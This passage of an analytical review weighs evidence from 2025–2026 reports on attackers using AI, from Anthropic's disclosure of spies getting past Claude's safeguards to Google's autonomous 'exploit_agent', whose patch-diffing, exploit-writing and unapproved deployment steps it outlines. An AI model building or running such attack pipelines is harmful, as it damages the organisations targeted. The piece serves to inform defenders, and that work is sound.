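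**Publicity.** The day after the report appeared, another security podcast, Three Buddy Problem, discussed what its episode notes called Anthropic's "conflicting self-promotion" (Guerrero-Saade, Naraine and Raiu, 2025, *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak*). The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt" (heise online, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). After a US senator reacted to the news, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Regulatory capture here means rules that end up protecting the companies they are supposed to restrain.

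Uren's newsletter doesn't answer this charge. Anthropic does stand to gain from the report, which also recommends AI for defence and describes how Anthropic's own investigators used Claude. But Anthropic also disclosed that spies had got past its safeguards and that Claude had made things up, which would be unusual admissions in an advertisement. The charge is a good reason to distrust the more dramatic wording, especially as the mistaken request rate and the looser version of the 80–90% figure both made the attack sound more impressive than the full report did. It is a weaker reason to doubt the break-ins, since Anthropic had informed the authorities and affected organisations, who could have contradicted it.

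## Reports based on victims, attack infrastructure and malware

Investigators who work from victims' systems, attackers' servers or malware usually have to infer what part AI played. Their clues are the style of the code, the pace of the attack and files left exposed, and some of these are much stronger than others.

### Low-skilled attackers at scale

In February 2026 Amazon reported that attackers with little skill had used AI to get into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls. These devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so whoever controls one has a way into the network. Wilson, Boileau and Gray put the story first in the summary of the Risky Business episode *A week of AI mishaps and skulduggery*, released on 25 February, and said the attackers used "AI-generated playbooks", or step-by-step instructions. The episode's notes also link to a post whose unnamed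 author thought the attackers just "ran existing tools" with a cool dashboard.

The post may be right without contradicting Amazon. Scanners and password-guessing scripts let beginners attack thousands of devices long before language models existed, so the attacks on the 600 firewalls did real damage but don't show how much AI helped. What the attackers did after they got in would be better evidence, because a fixed script is less useful in an unfamiliar network.

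Two days later Cimpanu reported that a hacker had stolen more than 150 gigabytes of data from several Mexican government bodies, including the tax authority and the national electoral institute. The data included 195 million taxpayer and voter records. (Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so many of them must appear more than once.) Cimpanu stated the theft as fact but wrote that the hacker "allegedly" used Claude to assemble the scripts that got him into the networks. He was right to hedge only the second claim, since it is easier to establish what data was stolen than how the hacker wrote his scripts. The item's headline, "Mexican government hacked using Claude", leaves out the "allegedly".

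### Faster intrusions

Uren's March review of industry reports appeared under the heading "The Dull Roar of AI-powered Cybercrime". Its evidence on speed came from CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest, two security firms that track how quickly intrusions unfold. These are the figures Uren gave:

| Measure | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to lateral movement (CrowdStrike) | Almost 100 minutes in 2021, then 48 minutes a year before the latest figure | About 30 minutes |
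| Fastest start of data theft (ReliaQuest) | 4 hours in 2024 | 6 minutes |
| Fastest attempt to copy data out (CrowdStrike) | None given | 4 minutes |

The average time is more informative than the record times, because a firm that handles more break-ins will probably see a faster record even if the typical attacker has not changed. CrowdStrike's four-minute record belongs to a group it calls Chatty Spider, which targets law firms and tries to copy files to Google Drive almost as soon as it reaches a workstation. A group that repeats one routine could be that quick with a simple script.

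CrowdStrike's average fell by about 38% in the latest year, compared with roughly 20% a year before that, so the decline sped up as AI tools spread. AI is a plausible reason, but the average would also fall if a larger share of the intrusions came from groups that were already fast.

Uren gave AI only part of the credit, for automation that AI assistants had made possible. Even that is an inference, because a timestamp shows when an intruder reached the next computer but not whether a model, a script or an experienced person chose the step.

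Uren also expected carefully targeted phishing to become common, even against people who were not worth the effort before. He cited a tool that the security firm Trend Micro had prototyped in a day, which turned LinkedIn profiles into personalized messages. He had found no attackers using the technique, though the criminals behind the romance scams in OpenAI's report were already choosing narrow audiences.

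### Zero-days and the limits of patching

If attackers move faster, the obvious response is to fix flaws faster. In the spring US officials were considering giving federal agencies three days, instead of three weeks, to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. Gray doubted this was realistic. "If people could patch quicker, they would probably already be doing it," he said on 6 May, according to StationLM's transcript of the episode.

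His co-hosts had other objections. Wilson feared that organisations would test patches less and install some that caused new faults. Arkin pointed out that a three-day deadline conflicts with the practice of waiting seven days before installing an update, in case somebody has tampered with it.

Their main example was cPanel, software for managing websites. Attackers had been using a flaw in it since February and had hit about 44,000 installations. Arkin thought an attacker with a prepared list of targets could take over every exposed installation within minutes, in which case neither three days nor three weeks would help.

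Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Gray recalled that people he knew in the early 2000s did this for a living, producing exploits for intelligence agencies. He thought AI had made it almost instant for some products, though harder for devices whose makers encrypt their updates. He therefore preferred "making yourself a small target", which means restricting who can reach a system at all. (Knocknoc, on whose board he sits, sells such controls.)

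There is some evidence against Gray's first point. In his newsletter of 27 February, Cimpanu had reported that British public bodies were fixing flaws in eight days on average, down from almost two months, after the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began scanning their networks and telling them what it found. The service covers more than 6,000 organisations. So organisations can patch much faster if someone helps them find the flaws. Arkin's point still holds, because eight days is far too slow against an attacker who needs minutes.

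In that episode, Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, the week's sponsor, called AI models "infinity script kiddies". (A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools.) SpecterOps sells software for finding the routes an attacker could take through a network.

On 11 May, five days after the episode, Google published its report on the first zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped to develop, so Gray was not reacting to it. The title of the next weekly episode refers to a different story. Several criminal groups had worked together on the exploit, which bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained over-explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating, and patterns typical of Python programs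 written by AI.

These are good signs that a model wrote at least part of the exploit. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google thought the model had spotted a mistaken assumption in the login process, a subtle kind of error that conventional scanning tools often miss. That is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the style of the exploit's code.

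Google's John Hultquist told reporters that for each such exploit Google could trace to AI, there were "probably many more". He may be right, since attackers can delete the comments, but that also means nobody can count these exploits.

Even so, the case supports Gray's advice better than any example in his episode. An attacker who can't reach a login page can't exploit a flaw in it, even if the maker doesn't know about the flaw and so hasn't released a patch. The case also shows another gap in Uren's advice from March, because phishing-resistant sign-in may do nothing if a flaw lets the attacker skip the second check.

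### A careful espionage group

In August, Bitdefender described seven malware families, five of them new to researchers, from a group it called SilkParasite. The group was far more skilled than the FortiGate attackers, and Bitdefender had medium confidence that it was linked to China. SilkParasite targeted governments in Central Asia, including those of Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan.

Uren thought the group worked like professionals. It wrote its malware in several programming languages, changed its servers and encryption keys between deployments, and first installed only a small program on each victim's system. It added functions such as recording keystrokes when it needed them. As a result, a defender who found one program learned little about the others.

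All this takes a lot of work, and Bitdefender suspected that AI had done some of it. The malware still contained test functions and placeholder encryption keys. Two of the programs also had the same overall design, although one was in Go and the other in C++, and they communicated with their operators differently. Bitdefender suspected that the group had written one specification and had AI implement it twice, but conceded that the resemblance was not conclusive.

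Uren considered this the first case with "a compelling story" of a competent espionage group building AI into its work. That judgement is stronger than the malware supports, because human programmers also leave test functions behind, and a team rewriting its own program in another language will naturally keep the design. The volume of work makes AI a likely explanation, but a well-funded state agency could have hired more programmers.

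A month later, Anthropic provided better support for Uren's general conclusion. Its records of the Russian espionage group that used Claude showed AI agents testing and rewriting malware, something Bitdefender could only infer.

After GTG-1002, the campaign Anthropic described in November 2025, Uren named China among the countries that would use AI for broad, risky hacking. SilkParasite, a group linked to China, also complicates that prediction. It apparently used AI to write code, where a mistake takes some time to debug but doesn't alert a victim. Uren drew this contrast himself in August, when he wrote that SilkParasite was not using AI for "yolo hacking", or hacking with little concern for the consequences.

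His views on Western agencies may have shifted too. In February, he and The Grugq discussed why the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, value stealth and "won't yolo AI". By late November, they had released a podcast edition called "Time for Five Eyes YOLO hacking". The title may be a joke or a provocation, but it at least suggests that they thought the question was worth reopening.

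Bitdefender published indicators of compromise, which critics had wanted from Anthropic. Uren expected the indicators to be less useful than they once would have been, because a group that already changes its traces between deployments and can quickly write replacement malware with AI should recover from exposure sooner. The forecast is sensible, and researchers can test it by measuring how long SilkParasite takes to return with new malware.

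### Attacks without an operator

Google's September report included a case that AI companies' account records would probably have missed. According to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*, a group that Google calls UNC6508, whose targets matched China's interests, ran an open-source model inside its victims' cloud systems. This gave the group free computing power and left no trail with a commercial AI provider, a loss of visibility that Uren had predicted in 2025.

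The same report described a credential theft that took less than six hours. ITPro reported that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instruction files prepared in advance. The six hours don't include the human work of writing those files, much as Anthropic's 80–90% figure didn't include building the attack framework.

In September Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, as eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reported. On 16 November it announced that it had. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described a system that Google named exploit_agent. It works in four steps:

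1. AI agents continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after its makers publish patches.
2. When a fix appears, the system works out which flaw the fix was meant to remove.
3. It writes an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit against targets without waiting for a person to approve it.

Much of the evidence came from the attackers' staging server, where they kept tools and stolen data. Data from victims suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because comments in the code were in Russian, but it named no group or state. The attackers also had scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, so the group evidently expected to find sites that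 others had already broken into.

This is much stronger evidence of AI's role than over-explanatory comments in an exploit, because Google had the system itself. But "without a human in the loop" describes what happens after someone starts the system. A configuration file had instructions for where to enter the keys for the AI services, so a person still had to set it up. Otto's account doesn't include the number of successful break-ins, which would show how well the system worked.

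Google also had a product to sell, and its short post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) both announced the findings and promoted its AI-based defences. That sales interest is a reason for caution about the word "era", but not for dismissing what was found on an attacker's server.

Risky Business took the title of episode 860, "Google: Agentic hacking has 'crossed a threshold'", from the heading of the full report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. The episode probably appeared on 18 November, since the main show normally comes out on Wednesdays, according to Risky Business' *Articles by category*.

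The show's own language had grown stronger by then. In March the summary of Uren and Jack's podcast described attackers' use of AI as not game-changing so far. In autumn the main show wrote that damage from the ARTEX framework "approaches crisis levels". Different people were speaking, but "crisis levels" is hard to reconcile with the dull roar that Uren described in March.

The NCSC, which has no product to sell, investigated a series of automated attacks that autumn. Some took services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold in the victim's systems. The NCSC's report *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents used tools a typical attacker already had. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, using open models or illegally resold access to commercial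 ones. Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, had described the activity a week earlier as unsophisticated but high in volume and pace.

This confirms Uren's March claim that attackers were using old techniques faster. It also shows that enough ordinary attacks can overwhelm an organisation that could have handled each one separately, so his claim was less reassuring than he made it sound.

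Google's count of zero-days in use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Attackers may be finding more flaws with AI, or defenders may be better at noticing exploits. The August figure is also only one month of data, so it may not show a trend.

### What defenders can do

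In October, patches for critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, tested the May claim that attackers could turn patches into exploits almost instantly. Risky Business published the episode "8-bit encryption, PHP megabugs and more" shortly before the patches came out. Its summary read, "We're watching to see if the internet burns down." Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the patches' release on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

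Gray was therefore right about the rush of exploits but overestimated their quality. Still, a single working exploit can cause great harm, and defenders lose time separating it from the ones that don't work.

His advice to be a small target works well for systems that only staff need to reach. It helps the French media sites that exploit_agent attacked less, since a news site has to be open to the public. Their owners still need to patch quickly, despite the drawbacks. The FortiGate case also complicates his advice, because people buy firewalls partly to make their networks harder to reach. Firewalls need protection too, starting with limits on who can open their login pages.

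The autumn attacks also cast doubt on a broader idea from the May episode, which Gray introduced by saying that the industry was turning from detection and response back to prevention. According to Otto, Google found that the automated tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Attackers like these are easier to spot than a group like SilkParasite, provided that someone is watching and can respond within hours. Whitehouse recommended both bringing everything exposed to the internet under control and making sure detection was ready.

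In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for the keys to its Amazon cloud systems, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). But related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.
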